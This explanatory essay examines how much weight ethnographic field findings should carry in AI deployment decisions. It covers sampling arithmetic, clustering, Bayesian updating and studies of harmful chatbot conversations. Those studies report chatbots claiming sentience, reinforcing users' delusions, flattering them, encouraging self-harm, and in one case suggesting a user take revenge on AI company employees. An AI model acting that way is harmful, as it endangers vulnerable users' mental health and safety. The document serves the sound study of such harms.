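# The Evidential Weight of Ethnographic Findings in AI Safety and Deployment Decisions

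## Ethnographic findings and deployment decisions

Ethnography is the study of people through sustained observation in their own setting, usually with interviews and documents. Anthropologists developed it to study small communities, and researchers in sociology, health and computing later used it in workplaces and hospitals. An ethnographer of artificial intelligence (AI) watches what nurses, police officers, benefit officials or chatbot users do with a system over weeks or months, and tries to work out why. A field finding is a claim about an AI system in use that is based on ethnography or closely similar qualitative fieldwork.

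A deployment decision is a choice to approve, modify, pause or withdraw an AI system in a given setting. Decision-makers rely mostly on numbers such as test scores, error rates and incident counts, whereas ethnographers give them written accounts of a few people in a few places. It is not obvious how much they should act on these accounts. Acting on a misleading report can deprive people of a useful system. Ignoring a sound one can also be a mistake, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it overruled testers who were uneasy about a ChatGPT update and had to withdraw it within days.

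### What ethnographers do

The classic method is participant observation, in which a researcher spends months or years actively involved with a group. The researcher talks with people as they work, interviews some of them at length, collects documents and writes field notes, then reads the notes for patterns and for events that do not fit them. *A Critical Enquiry into Variability of Insecticidal Net Use in Cambodia*, a malaria project, illustrates the labour involved. The researchers made four two-month visits to the villages during a trial and another for a follow-up study. They entered every observation and conversation as a separate record in a database so they could compare what villagers did with what they reported doing.

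Fieldwork on AI follows the same pattern in offices and clinics. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* describes researchers who join medical AI projects, shadow the developers and clinicians, and analyse their notes to find out why a team chose one approach over another. In a project on brain implants, the researchers found a gap in the planning for the end of clinical trials, including who would maintain the devices afterwards, and concluded that such trials need exit plans. The protocol *Evaluating the safety and patient impacts of an artificial intelligence command centre* has ethnographers in a hospital compare the work programme leads planned with the work staff actually do, and record unintended consequences as they appear.

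An ethnographer aims to produce a thick description, an account that records what people did along with the context and meanings that make it intelligible. In *Thick Description*, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who made the term famous, borrowed an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to signal to a friend. A camera would record identical movements. A third boy may be mocking the wink, or practising the mockery at home in front of a mirror. The thin description, "contracting the eyelid", covers all these cases. To tell them apart, an observer has to know the local code, who was meant to see the signal, and what the boy was trying to do.

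An AI system's logs often record what people did but not why. Suppose a log contains a thousand entries in which a clinician accepted the system's recommendation. Some clinicians may have agreed with it. Others may have accepted it because rejecting it required a written justification, or because a manager reviewed rejections every month. These reasons have very different implications for safety, but the log entries are the same.

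In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) treat the thickness of a description as a matter of degree. They point out that plenty of qualitative material is thin, and that a set of several variables can capture some context. Their explanation of why institutions prefer thin descriptions also bears on deployment. An organisation that wants to compare thousands of cases has to describe them all in the same terms, which removes the local context.

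Geertz claimed no special authority for ethnographic findings, which he called "not privileged, just particular". He also warned that interpretive accounts tend to escape systematic assessment, a weakness any decision-maker should keep in mind. A reader either sees the point or does not, and the author's supposed sensitivity takes the place of a check. Geertz thought this unacceptable in a field that calls itself a science, and saw no reason in principle why an interpretation should be harder to appraise than a biological observation.

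### Field findings and other evidence

A hospital case from before the current wave of AI shows what observation can add. Greenhalgh and Swinglehurst (2011), in *Studying technology use as social practice*, discuss a study by Han and colleagues of a children's hospital that introduced a computerised system for ordering drugs and tests. The researchers expected deaths to fall, but mortality rose from 2.80% to 6.57%.

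The explanation came from a plain narrative of how admissions worked. Before the change, a doctor in intensive care could order drugs as soon as the transport team radioed in, and a nurse prepared them while the child was still on the way. Under the new system, staff could not enter orders until the child had arrived and been registered. Each order then took about ten clicks and one to two minutes, compared with a few seconds on paper, and at busy times the wireless network slowed or the screen seemed to freeze. The system had been tested extensively before its release.

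Han and colleagues were not doing ethnography, and Greenhalgh and Swinglehurst call the observations relatively crude. The case is also limited as proof because a before-and-after comparison cannot exclude other changes at the hospital. Han and colleagues turned to the narrative only after the figures had surprised them. It still helps to ask what other kinds of evidence would have shown.

Ethnographers record routine events as well as problems, and they keep notes that others can use to check their account. One doctor's complaint about a frozen screen, by contrast, would be an anecdote. It could be accurate, but nobody would have looked for the days when the screen worked or asked whether the delay affected a patient.

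A usability test gives people set tasks in a prepared setting. It would have measured the ten clicks but probably missed the lost preparation time, because a typical test begins with a patient who is already in the system. Surveys ask many people the same questions, so they are good for counting answers, but only to questions the designers thought to ask. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that an AI model gets right. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and allow models to be compared, but most leave out the ward, the colleagues and the registration desk.

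Ethnographic findings can reveal a cause nobody had thought to measure and show the steps from that cause to a harm. They are worse than surveys for estimating how common something is, and worse than benchmarks for ranking systems.

### Sustained fieldwork and a few interviews

Much research called ethnography involves little observation. Health researchers now often visit a site intermittently or for short periods, according to *Combining ethnography and conversation analysis to explore interaction in dementia care settings*. Trundle, Gardner and Phillips (2024), in *The Ethnographic Interview*, cite a review of a decade of ethnographic articles in medical anthropology and health science journals, in which on average 44% of the projects used no participant observation. They defend the practice on the grounds that observation in clinics is sometimes impossible or unethical, funders rarely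 pay for long stays, and the ideal of uninterrupted fieldwork excludes many researchers with care duties. In their view, the researcher's disposition makes an interview ethnographic: openness to having misunderstood the problem, attention to the setting, and willingness to let the interviewee steer.

Jerolmack and Khan (2014) make the main counterargument in *Talk Is Cheap*. They argue that what people say is often a poor predictor of what they do, and that researchers who infer conduct from verbal accounts commit the "attitudinal fallacy". In their view, ethnographers routinely try to explain the gap between attitude and behaviour, while interview and survey researchers regularly ignore it. Cerulo (2014) offered three suggestions for moderating this critique in *Reassessing the Problem Response to Jerolmack and Khan*.

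How much weight an ethnographic finding should carry in a deployment decision depends on the claim it supports. Talking to benefit applicants is the right way to find out whether they feel humiliated by an automated interview. But interviews are weak evidence that caseworkers override a risk score when a supervisor is absent, because caseworkers may not notice the habit or may not want to admit it. Even modest observation helps in such cases. *A multi-level qualitative analysis of Telehomecare in Ontario* drew on about 33 hours of observation of 29 people, little more than an hour each, and this was enough to show where practice matched or departed from what participants had told the researchers.

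A short visit shows a researcher only a small and possibly untypical part of the work. Someone who stays for months sees night shifts, network failures and new staff, and learns whether people keep using the system after the trainers leave. Authenticity, which includes extended fieldwork, is one of three criteria that Greenhalgh and Swinglehurst give for rigorous ethnography. Plausibility requires explanations that make sense to the participants and fit into a coherent account. Criticality requires the researcher to question what everyone on the site takes for granted. Of the three, plausibility is the weakest test of truth, since participants can agree on a coherent story that is wrong.

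Many studies of AI fall between long-term fieldwork and interviews alone. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* examined a generative AI tool that advises clinicians in Kenya. The researchers chose eight of a provider's 16 clinics to include both heavy and light users of the tool, and combined structured observation with interviews and group discussions among 42 staff. This method is close to ethnographic fieldwork, and its results count as field findings, though a reader should ask how much of each claim comes from observation and how much from what staff said.

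### Decisions, thresholds and evidential weight

Three kinds of organisation make most deployment decisions. A developer decides whether to release a system, and its choice affects every user at once. A buyer, such as a hospital, a police force or a welfare agency, decides whether to use the system on its own premises and under what rules. A regulator can permit or forbid it across a whole jurisdiction. Each can halt the system by pausing or withdrawing it, approve it for a first release or for wider use, or insist on a modification. The modification need not be to the software. The children's hospital, for example, later corrected the policy that had blocked orders before a child's arrival. A finding from one ward bears most directly on the buyer's decision, because that decision affects the place that was studied.

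Decision-makers often try to decide in advance what evidence will change their decisions. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk, or of a measured stand-in for risk, at which a required action changes. A numerical threshold needs a quantity, a population and period over which somebody measures it, a cut-off, and an action. The children's hospital could have adopted the rule "if more than 4% of these patients die in any six months, suspend the ordering system". The death rate of 6.57% would then have required a suspension. From that figure alone, the managers could not have known whether to scrap the system, buy more network capacity or let doctors order before arrival. The narrative pointed to specific repairs, but without the death rate nobody would have known how urgent they were.

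The companies that build the most capable AI models publish frameworks with somewhat different thresholds. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) describe how these frameworks converge on a few dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and loss of control over AI. When a model reaches a critical capability in one of these areas, the company must act. Most of the frameworks have no trigger for discriminatory harm in housing, employment or criminal justice. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions, including Nvidia's framework, which requires an ethics committee to review cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale". If an ethnographer documents unfair treatment in a welfare office, the finding will therefore usually not fall under any threshold in a developer's framework.

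Evidential weight is how far a finding should change what a decision-maker believes about a stated claim. The same finding can carry different weight for different claims, so a study cannot be judged "strong evidence" until the claim is named. The account of the children's hospital is strong evidence that the registration rule delayed treatment there, much weaker evidence that the rule caused most of the additional deaths, and very weak evidence that computerised ordering endangers children in general.

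Disputes about field findings often run together three questions that need different evidence.

- Is the finding true of its site? Field notes, hospital records, a second observer and the staff themselves can all help to settle this. Sample size in the statistician's sense has little to do with it when the claim concerns only that ward.
- Does the finding hold elsewhere? This depends on whether other sites share the conditions that produced it. A hospital that lets doctors place orders before a patient arrives lacks the cause of the delay, even if it runs identical software.
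- Does the finding justify action? Here the decision-maker also needs to know how bad the harm is, what the available remedies cost, and what people would use in place of the system.

Whether a finding holds widely and whether it justifies a change are separate questions. A finding may be true of only one clinic and still justify a change there. Even a finding that holds at every site may not justify a change, because the harm is slight and the older procedure was worse. Evidence from a single ward is too narrow to support a national ban, but it is a mistake to dismiss it for that reason when a nurse wants that ward's settings changed. Advocates of fieldwork make the opposite mistake when they treat a vivid and accurate account of one place as though it settled what a regulator should do.

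### How AI safety researchers use and rate such evidence

Silva and Oduro measured how rarely safety research draws on people or on systems in use. They collected 69,344 papers accepted at ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and had language models classify the 69,290 with usable abstracts by title and abstract. The models identified 2,182 papers as AI safety and 4,226 as AI ethics, and recorded the methods and evidence in each. A paper could fall under several headings.

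| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

About two dozen safety papers studied people, and fewer than twenty drew on deployed systems. Ethnographies can only be a fraction of these, since "human studies" is a much wider category. But the counts may understate the amount of fieldwork. An abstract may not mention fieldwork that the paper contains. Silva and Oduro also chose a narrow definition of safety, centred on aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems, so most work on social bias counts as ethics. And the ten conferences do not include the main venues for human-computer interaction or any journal of anthropology or sociology, where ethnographers of technology often publish.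 The figures therefore describe what safety researchers present at these conferences rather than how much fieldwork on AI exists.

Health research has a similar imbalance. Greenhalgh and Swinglehurst found 35 studies of electronic patient records with an ethnographic element, while earlier systematic reviews covered more than 2,000 experimental and quasi-experimental ones. The review *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* covered 38 studies, of which 21 analysed performance metrics and 11 used a survey or questionnaire.

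Researchers may value a method they seldom use. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. The respondents were 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers (from fields such as psychology and human-computer interaction), 25 in governance and 10 in normative work such as philosophy. The survey covered "human research", their term for any direct collection of data from people, including experiments and questionnaires as well as fieldwork.

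Respondents in every discipline said they valued such research more than they practised it. Sociotechnical researchers practised it more, and wanted to practise it more, than technical and governance researchers did. When asked what they would like to do, respondents preferred field studies to laboratory studies, which was the only significant preference among the pairs of methods offered. Their preferences for qualitative and quantitative work were about equal.

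Another part of the survey described four risks (eroding programming skills, the marginalisation of smaller languages, biased decisions and human extinction) and asked how useful various methods would be against each. Sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people 0.74 points above other methods on a five-point scale. This preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers and 0.24 points smaller among governance researchers, though only the first difference was statistically significant. It also shrank by 0.38 points for low-risk scenarios and by 0.33 for distant ones. Added together, these estimates imply that technical researchers favour methods involving people by about 0.4 points for a serious present-day risk, but lean slightly against them for a minor and distant one. The sixteen methods did not include ethnography, and the closest was interviewing teams that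 had deployed powerful systems.

Respondents rated lack of time as their biggest obstacle (2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4), followed by lack of funding (2.3). Doubts about the usefulness or robustness of human studies scored only 1.2, with the same rating from technical and sociotechnical researchers. Interviewees expressed more distrust. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be "easier to manipulate" than quantitative evidence. A sociotechnical researcher complained of an obsession with scale and insisted that careful work with ten people can teach a great deal. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had abandoned a $300,000 human study after losing a grant.

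Bo and colleagues admit that their sample leans towards people sympathetic to human research. They recruited mainly from one conference on safe and ethical AI and from their own networks. Over 90% of respondents worked in North America or Europe, and only seven came from industry. Those who volunteered for interviews were probably well disposed already, so the most sceptical researchers are likely to be missing. Bo and colleagues infer that the real divide between disciplines is wider than the one they measured, which is plausible, though they cannot confirm it from their data. The same bias probably makes general approval of human research look stronger than it is, especially inside the companies that decide whether to release the largest models.

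## What a few observations show about whether and how often a harm occurs

An existence claim is that something happens at least once under stated conditions, while a frequency claim is about how often it happens in a stated population. One well-documented admission at the children's hospital proves the existence claim that the registration rule delayed a sick child's drugs. The same admission hardly supports the frequency claim that the rule delays drugs in a fifth of admissions, because the delay could have affected every child or one in a thousand.

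A single case can more easily prove that an event happened than that it caused harm. An observer can see a child's nurse wait ten minutes for an order, and a time-stamped record can confirm the delay. But whether the delay harmed the child depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody saw.

Decision-makers need to know both whether a harm occurs and how often. A system with millions of users will eventually fail in almost every way it can, so proof that a failure has occurred does not distinguish a good system from a bad one. But someone has to notice a type of failure before anyone can count how often it happens.

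### What a single case can refute

*Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006), by the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, is the best-known defence of learning from one case. It relies on the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of falsification, according to which a single contrary observation refutes a general claim, as one black swan refutes "all swans are white". Flyvbjerg thinks close study is especially good at finding black swans, because what looks white from a distance often turns out to be black. In his own example, the Danish city of Aalborg, he found that business leaders and city officials had formed a secret council that made important planning decisions in place of the elected one.

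Flyvbjerg also argues that a well-chosen case can support a general claim. An occupational medicine clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents caused brain damage in workers. It looked for a workplace that followed every safety rule instead of sampling workplaces at random. If workers there had brain damage, workers at less careful firms probably did too. Flyvbjerg calls this a critical case. A hospital could test an AI tool the same way by sending an observer to its best-staffed and best-trained ward.

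It is hard to know whether a case is critical. Flyvbjerg chose Aalborg because he believed that rational planning was stronger there than anywhere else in Denmark, so if power could override it there, power could override it everywhere. Halfway through the research he realised that the local chamber of commerce was also unusually powerful, which undermined the inference. He concedes that no general method identifies critical cases with certainty. The researcher has to know how the chosen site compares with others that often nobody has studied.

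Sarmiento, Whelan and Sprenger (2018), in *Case Studies and Popperian Falsification*, accept Flyvbjerg's logic but argue that a single observation can refute only a claim that is supposed to hold in all cases. By contrast, they note that a non-smoker with lung cancer slightly weakens the claim that "smokers are more likely than non-smokers to develop lung cancer", but no limited number of such people can refute it. They add that even a statistical test does not strictly refute a probabilistic claim, because improbable results sometimes occur and a sensible reader also considers how plausible the claim was beforehand.

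How much this restriction matters depends on how many claims about social life are universal. A blog post, *Flyvbjerg and two types of hypotheses*, argues that human affairs are too varied for absolute claims to be true often. It also points out a tension in Flyvbjerg's essay, which states elsewhere that the study of human affairs contains no universals. If so, a counterexample has little to refute. The objection is fair, but it has less force in deployment decisions because companies and agencies make universal claims about their systems, whether or not such claims are ever true.

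The claim that a system is "safe in use" can mean that it will never harm a patient, in which case one confirmed harm refutes it. If the claim means that the system harms fewer than one patient in 10,000, one case from a small study only weakens it. If it means that the system harms fewer patients than the procedure it replaced, one case has little bearing until somebody counts the harms of the old procedure. Engineers and regulators rarely mean that a system will never cause harm, so a critic with one bad case has usually not refuted them. But a supplier who promised that it never would, and after the first case says that harm is rare, should tell its customers how often it expects harm to occur.

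Claims about individual safeguards are more often universal, so a small test can refute them. In October 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media reported on a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that is meant to alert parents to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, the testers used little more than a dozen accounts and found that alerts often came late or not at all. If the alerts are supposed to work every time, a dozen accounts are more than enough to show that they do not. OpenAI did not object to the number of accounts, but replied that linking a parent's account can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the controls were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. The dispute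 is about whether the alerts failed under the conditions in which they are meant to work, and testing more accounts would not settle it. The figures on teenage use that OpenAI released the same day, such as the average of under 15 minutes a day, would not settle it either, because they do not measure whether the alerts work.

### How much a small study can miss

A researcher who visits a few sites may simply not come across a problem. Suppose a fault affects a proportion p of the clinics that use a system, and the researcher visits n clinics at random. The chance that the first clinic is free of the fault is 1 − p. The chance that all n are free of it is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. In every other case the researcher sees the fault at least once, and the chance of that is

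1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault occurs in 5% of clinics, a researcher who visits 11 of them has a 1 − 0.95^11, or 43%, chance of seeing it at least once, and so will probably miss it. Designers of usability tests for medical devices use the same formula to decide how many users to watch.

| Clinics with the fault | Chance of seeing it in 11 visits | Visits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.95% | 5 |
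| 20% | 91% | 14 |
| 5% | 43% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.07% | 0.8% | about 4,280 |

Eleven visits are plenty for finding a common fault and nearly useless for finding a rare one.

Now suppose that the researcher has visited 11 clinics and seen no fault. The usual way to find the highest rate that this result leaves open is to keep every rate that would produce it at least 5% of the time. The limit lies where (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

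p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If visits to 11 clinics find no problem, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of clinics with the problem is 24%. For larger samples the limit is about 3 divided by the number of visits, so 300 clean visits leave open a rate of about 1%. Eleven clean visits therefore don't establish that fewer than 5% of clinics have the problem, but they are strong evidence that it isn't present in half of them, because at that rate 11 clean visits would occur only about once in 2,000 attempts.

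The 95% confidence in this bound describes the method. If the true rate were 24% or more, a researcher making 11 visits would fail to observe the harm at most one time in 20. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 24%. That conclusion would require a prior view of which rates are plausible and a way of revising it, such as a likelihood ratio.

Finding a fault in one of 11 clinics proves that the fault exists but leaves its frequency very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the share of clinics affected runs from about 0.2% to 41%.

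### Many observations at few sites

Ethnographers usually spend weeks at a few sites and record hundreds of events, which can make the sample look larger than it is. Events at one clinic resemble each other because the staff, the network and the manager are the same. Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, r, which is 0 if two events at the same clinic are no more alike than two events at different clinics, and 1 if all the events at a clinic are identical.

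To see what this does to a sample, take k clinics with m observations at each, so that n = km. Let s² be the variance of one observation. The variance of a sum is the variance of each term plus the covariance of every pair of terms, counted in both orders. A clinic contributes m variances of s² and m(m − 1) covariances of rs², which add up to ms²[1 + (m − 1)r]. Summing over k independent clinics and dividing by n² gives the variance of the overall average, (s²/n)[1 + (m − 1)r]. An average of N independent observations has variance s²/N. The two are equal when

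N = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Suppose a study makes 200 observations, 50 at each of four clinics, with a correlation of 0.1 within a clinic. Dividing 200 by 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 shows that they carry about as much information as 34 independent observations. If none of the 200 showed the fault, ignoring the clustering would give an upper bound of 1.5% on its rate. With 34 independent observations, the bound is roughly 8%.

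Longer stays help little, because N cannot exceed k/r, which is 40, however many events the researcher records at those four clinics. Spreading the same 200 observations over 20 clinics would raise N to 105. N also depends heavily on r, which four clinics are too few to estimate well. If r were 0.3 instead of 0.1, N for the 200 observations at four clinics would be about 13.

This correction applies to claims about how often something happens. A researcher who wants to know why something goes wrong may learn more from the fiftieth event at one clinic than from the first event at another, because by the fiftieth the staff have stopped explaining and the researcher knows the routine.

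### Sites chosen on purpose

All of this arithmetic assumes that the researcher draws sites at random from the population. The first two formulas also assume that visits are independent and that the observer always recognises the fault. An observer who notices it only half the time has a 24% chance of finding the 5% fault by visiting 11 clinics, instead of 43%.

Population size can matter too. The provider in the Kenyan study of a clinical advice tool had 16 clinics, and the researchers visited eight. If they had drawn those eight at random and found no fault, they could have concluded at 95% confidence that at most three of the 16 were faulty. The formula above, which treats the population as unlimited, would have given a limit of about five.

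In fact, the researchers in Kenya chose their clinics to include both heavy and light users of the tool. Most ethnographers choose sites or people for what they are likely to reveal, a practice called purposive sampling. A researcher who goes where problems are likely has a better chance of finding them than the formula gives, but nobody can calculate how much better. The share of sites with problems in such a sample will also overstate the share in the population.

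A finding of no problems is harder to interpret. It is more reassuring when it comes from the sites where a problem was most likely than from random sites, and much less reassuring when the supplier recommended the sites. The 24% bound does not apply to either of these chosen samples, and a researcher who quotes it claims more precision than the study has. It is better to explain why the sites were likely or unlikely to have the problem, as the clinic did with its model workplace, and let readers judge the reasons.

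### Harmful chatbot conversations

In 2025 the press carried many stories of people who had become delusional during long conversations with chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, or whose families did. Some were recruited through an online survey, some through a support group called the Human Line Project, and others through journalists who had investigated their stories. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers developed 28 categories, largely from a close reading of the transcripts, and then used a language model to apply them to every message. The study was not ethnography in the full sense, because nobody watched the users as they typed.

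The logs show that certain things happen. In all but one, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend, and the chatbot suggested that he revive her first and take revenge afterwards. This one exchange refutes the claim that chatbots never encourage violence. Another log came from a user who died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts in 69 messages. According to the model's coding, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56.4% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to 9.9%.

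Because the logs preserve the order of events, the researchers could also look for patterns within conversations. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations went on more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. Moore and colleagues present these as correlations and do not conclude that the chatbots caused the delusions.

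Moore and colleagues' percentages describe 19 people and cannot be extended to chatbot users in general. The researchers sought out people who had reported harm and discarded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so all 19 showed delusions because of how they were selected. The large number of messages does not make up for the small number of users. There were about 20,600 messages per user, and if the correlation among one user's messages is 0.1, the clustering formula reduces the total of 391,562 to about 190 independent observations, or to 38 if the correlation is 0.5. Moore and colleagues did allow for clustering by user when they estimated the link with longer conversations.

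Coding errors add to the uncertainty. The model's codes matched the majority view of human raters on 77.9% of a test sample. The paper also gives two different figures, 33.3% and 17%, for how often chatbots encouraged users who had expressed violent thoughts. Errors like these matter much more for the percentages than for claims that a behavior occurred at all, which a reader can check against the quoted messages.

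OpenAI had the denominator that the 19 logs lacked. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of all weekly users whose messages showed signs of three problems. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published these shares and now has more than 1.2 billion. Multiplying the shares by the number of weekly users gives the following numbers of people.

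| Signs in a given week | Share of users | October 2025 | December 2026, if the share is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

One person can appear in more than one row, so the rows should not be added. The last column is a rough guide at best, because the models and the users have changed since October 2025.

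No study of 19 people could have produced these shares. Because the shares are so small, Moore and colleagues had to seek out people who had come to harm. A researcher who followed 11 random ChatGPT users for a week would have had less than a 1% chance of meeting one with signs of psychosis or mania. Even large collections of everyday chats may not help. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) argue in *DelusionEval* that the existing ones do not capture the long conversations and emotional dynamics that matter for vulnerable users.

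But OpenAI counted signs of distress, and many people would have been in distress even without a chatbot. Someone who arrives with psychosis and receives a careful reply counts the same as someone whose delusion the chatbot reinforced. A weekly share also does not show whether the same people are counted every week or new people replace them. If new people replace them, the number affected over a year would be far higher.

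Small detection errors can also greatly distort estimates of a rate this low. Suppose that 700 of every million users actually show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly, so the measured share would be 0.16% instead of 0.07%. OpenAI makes the same point with the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and warns that its estimates may change materially. In the study by Moore and colleagues, a model flagged 133 messages as violent thoughts, but two researchers who read them all confirmed only 82.

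A larger collection of cases still does not show how often the harm occurs. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that people submitted to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026. Clinicians judged that delusions were present in 102 of the reports, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Four reports described a suicide. The sample is almost ten times as large as that of Moore and colleagues, but it consists entirely of reports from people who wanted to report harm. The Human Line Project also supplied some of Moore and colleagues' 19 logs, so the two studies may not be fully independent.

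The results also depended heavily on who was reporting. Ninety of the reports came from people close to the user, such as relatives, partners and friends. The proportion that mentioned social isolation differed by 54 percentage points between these reports and the users' own. Morrin and colleagues are right to call their findings preliminary signal detection and to draw no conclusion about prevalence or cause. The reports strengthen the case that such harms are real and varied, and give clinicians an idea of what to look for.

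A second estimated rate comes from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, who ran about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude through an automated classifier. Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* reports that about one conversation in 1,300, or 0.08%, had severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality. The similarity to OpenAI's 0.07% means little, because OpenAI's figure is a share of people rather than conversations. The researchers also measured only the potential for distortion and did not confirm that anyone came to harm.

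The share of users harmed by chatbots therefore remains unknown. To estimate it, researchers would have to follow a random sample of users over time and compare them with similar people who use chatbots less or not at all. Researchers outside the chatbot companies cannot easily draw such a sample. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames much of the gap on the companies' secrecy. Moore and colleagues ask the companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline conversations with independent researchers.

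The evidence is also ageing, because 81% of the conversations in the 19 logs were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from October 2026 that linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting, without establishing that the chatbot caused them. Independent researchers have found that newer models are less likely to reinforce delusions. The logs still show what GPT-4o did, but they are weaker evidence about its successors. About 12% of the conversations were with GPT-5, and Moore and colleagues found flattery and delusions in those too.

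OpenAI reports that its newer models follow its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. If failures were independent, the detection formula would give a conversation with 100 responses and a 1% failure rate a 63% chance of containing at least one failure. In practice, failures probably cluster in a few difficult conversations, so fewer users would encounter one, but those who did would encounter several.

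## How much one field finding should change a belief

An upper confidence limit shows which rates of harm a result leaves open, but not how strongly anyone should believe that a system causes the harm. To judge that, a decision-maker needs a starting belief and a rule for revising it. The standard rule is Bayes' rule, which works for one observation as well as for a thousand.

How much a finding should change belief in a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. A ratio of exactly 1 should not change belief in the claim, because the finding was equally likely either way.

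Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. The probability that H is true and E occurs is P(H) × P(E | H), where the upright bar means "given". The probability that H is false and E occurs is P(not H) × P(E | not H). Once E has occurred, the odds on H are the first product divided by the second:

new odds = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H) = old odds × likelihood ratio

Fairfield and Charman apply Bayes' rule to case studies in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (2017). They argue that it suits qualitative research because it needs no random sample and can deal with events that happened only once. Their later book, *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference* (2022), includes participant observation among the clues a researcher can use.

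### A triage tool that stays silent

Suppose an emergency department uses an AI tool to alert nurses to patients who may deteriorate, and an observer sees nurses delay a patient's treatment because the tool gave no alert. Before the visit, the hospital's safety officer gave a 2% probability (the prior) to the claim that the tool causes such delays at sites of this kind. The officer thinks the observer would have a 90% chance of seeing such a delay if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false.

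The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A probability of 2% equals odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 49, which is a probability of 9/58, or about 16%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such tools, 20 would cause delays at sites of this kind. An observer would see the scene with 18 of those 20 and with 98 of the other 980. So 18 of the 116 scenes, or about 16%, would come from a tool with the general problem. The officer should consider the claim about eight times as likely as before, but still probably false. Whether 16% is enough to act on depends on the harm and on the drawbacks of acting.

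The figure of 0.1 is easy to get wrong because it has to cover every other way the scene could have come about. Fairfield and Charman illustrate this with a murder suspect's glove found at the scene of the crime. The glove is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if that other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. They advise researchers to compare a claim with specific rival explanations, not just with the possibility that it is false. In the emergency department, the rival might be that too few nurses were on shift and the patient would have waited anyway. If that were the only rival, and it would produce such a scene 30% of the time, the ratio would be 3 and the belief would rise only to about 6%.

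Statements by staff need similar care. Fairfield and Charman treat the evidence as "this source said X" rather than as X itself. In their example, a president's adviser credits a pension reform to the president's public appeals, while the rival explanation is that the chief of staff bribed members of congress. The adviser might well say this under either explanation, so the statement is weak evidence for choosing between them. A nurse who faces a complaint about a late treatment has a similar motive to blame a screen that gave no alert.

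### Hoop tests and smoking guns

In *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorts evidence into four tests, according to whether the prediction behind it is certain, unique, both or neither. A prediction is certain if the claim firmly implies it, and unique if no other known explanation implies it.

A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true but could also exist if it is false. A murderer must have been in town on the day of the murder, so a suspect who was elsewhere is innocent, but many innocent people were in town too. Similarly, if a patient was delayed because the tool gave no alert, its log must contain no alert for that patient. Finding one would refute this explanation, but finding none supports it only slightly, because the tool gives no alert for most patients.

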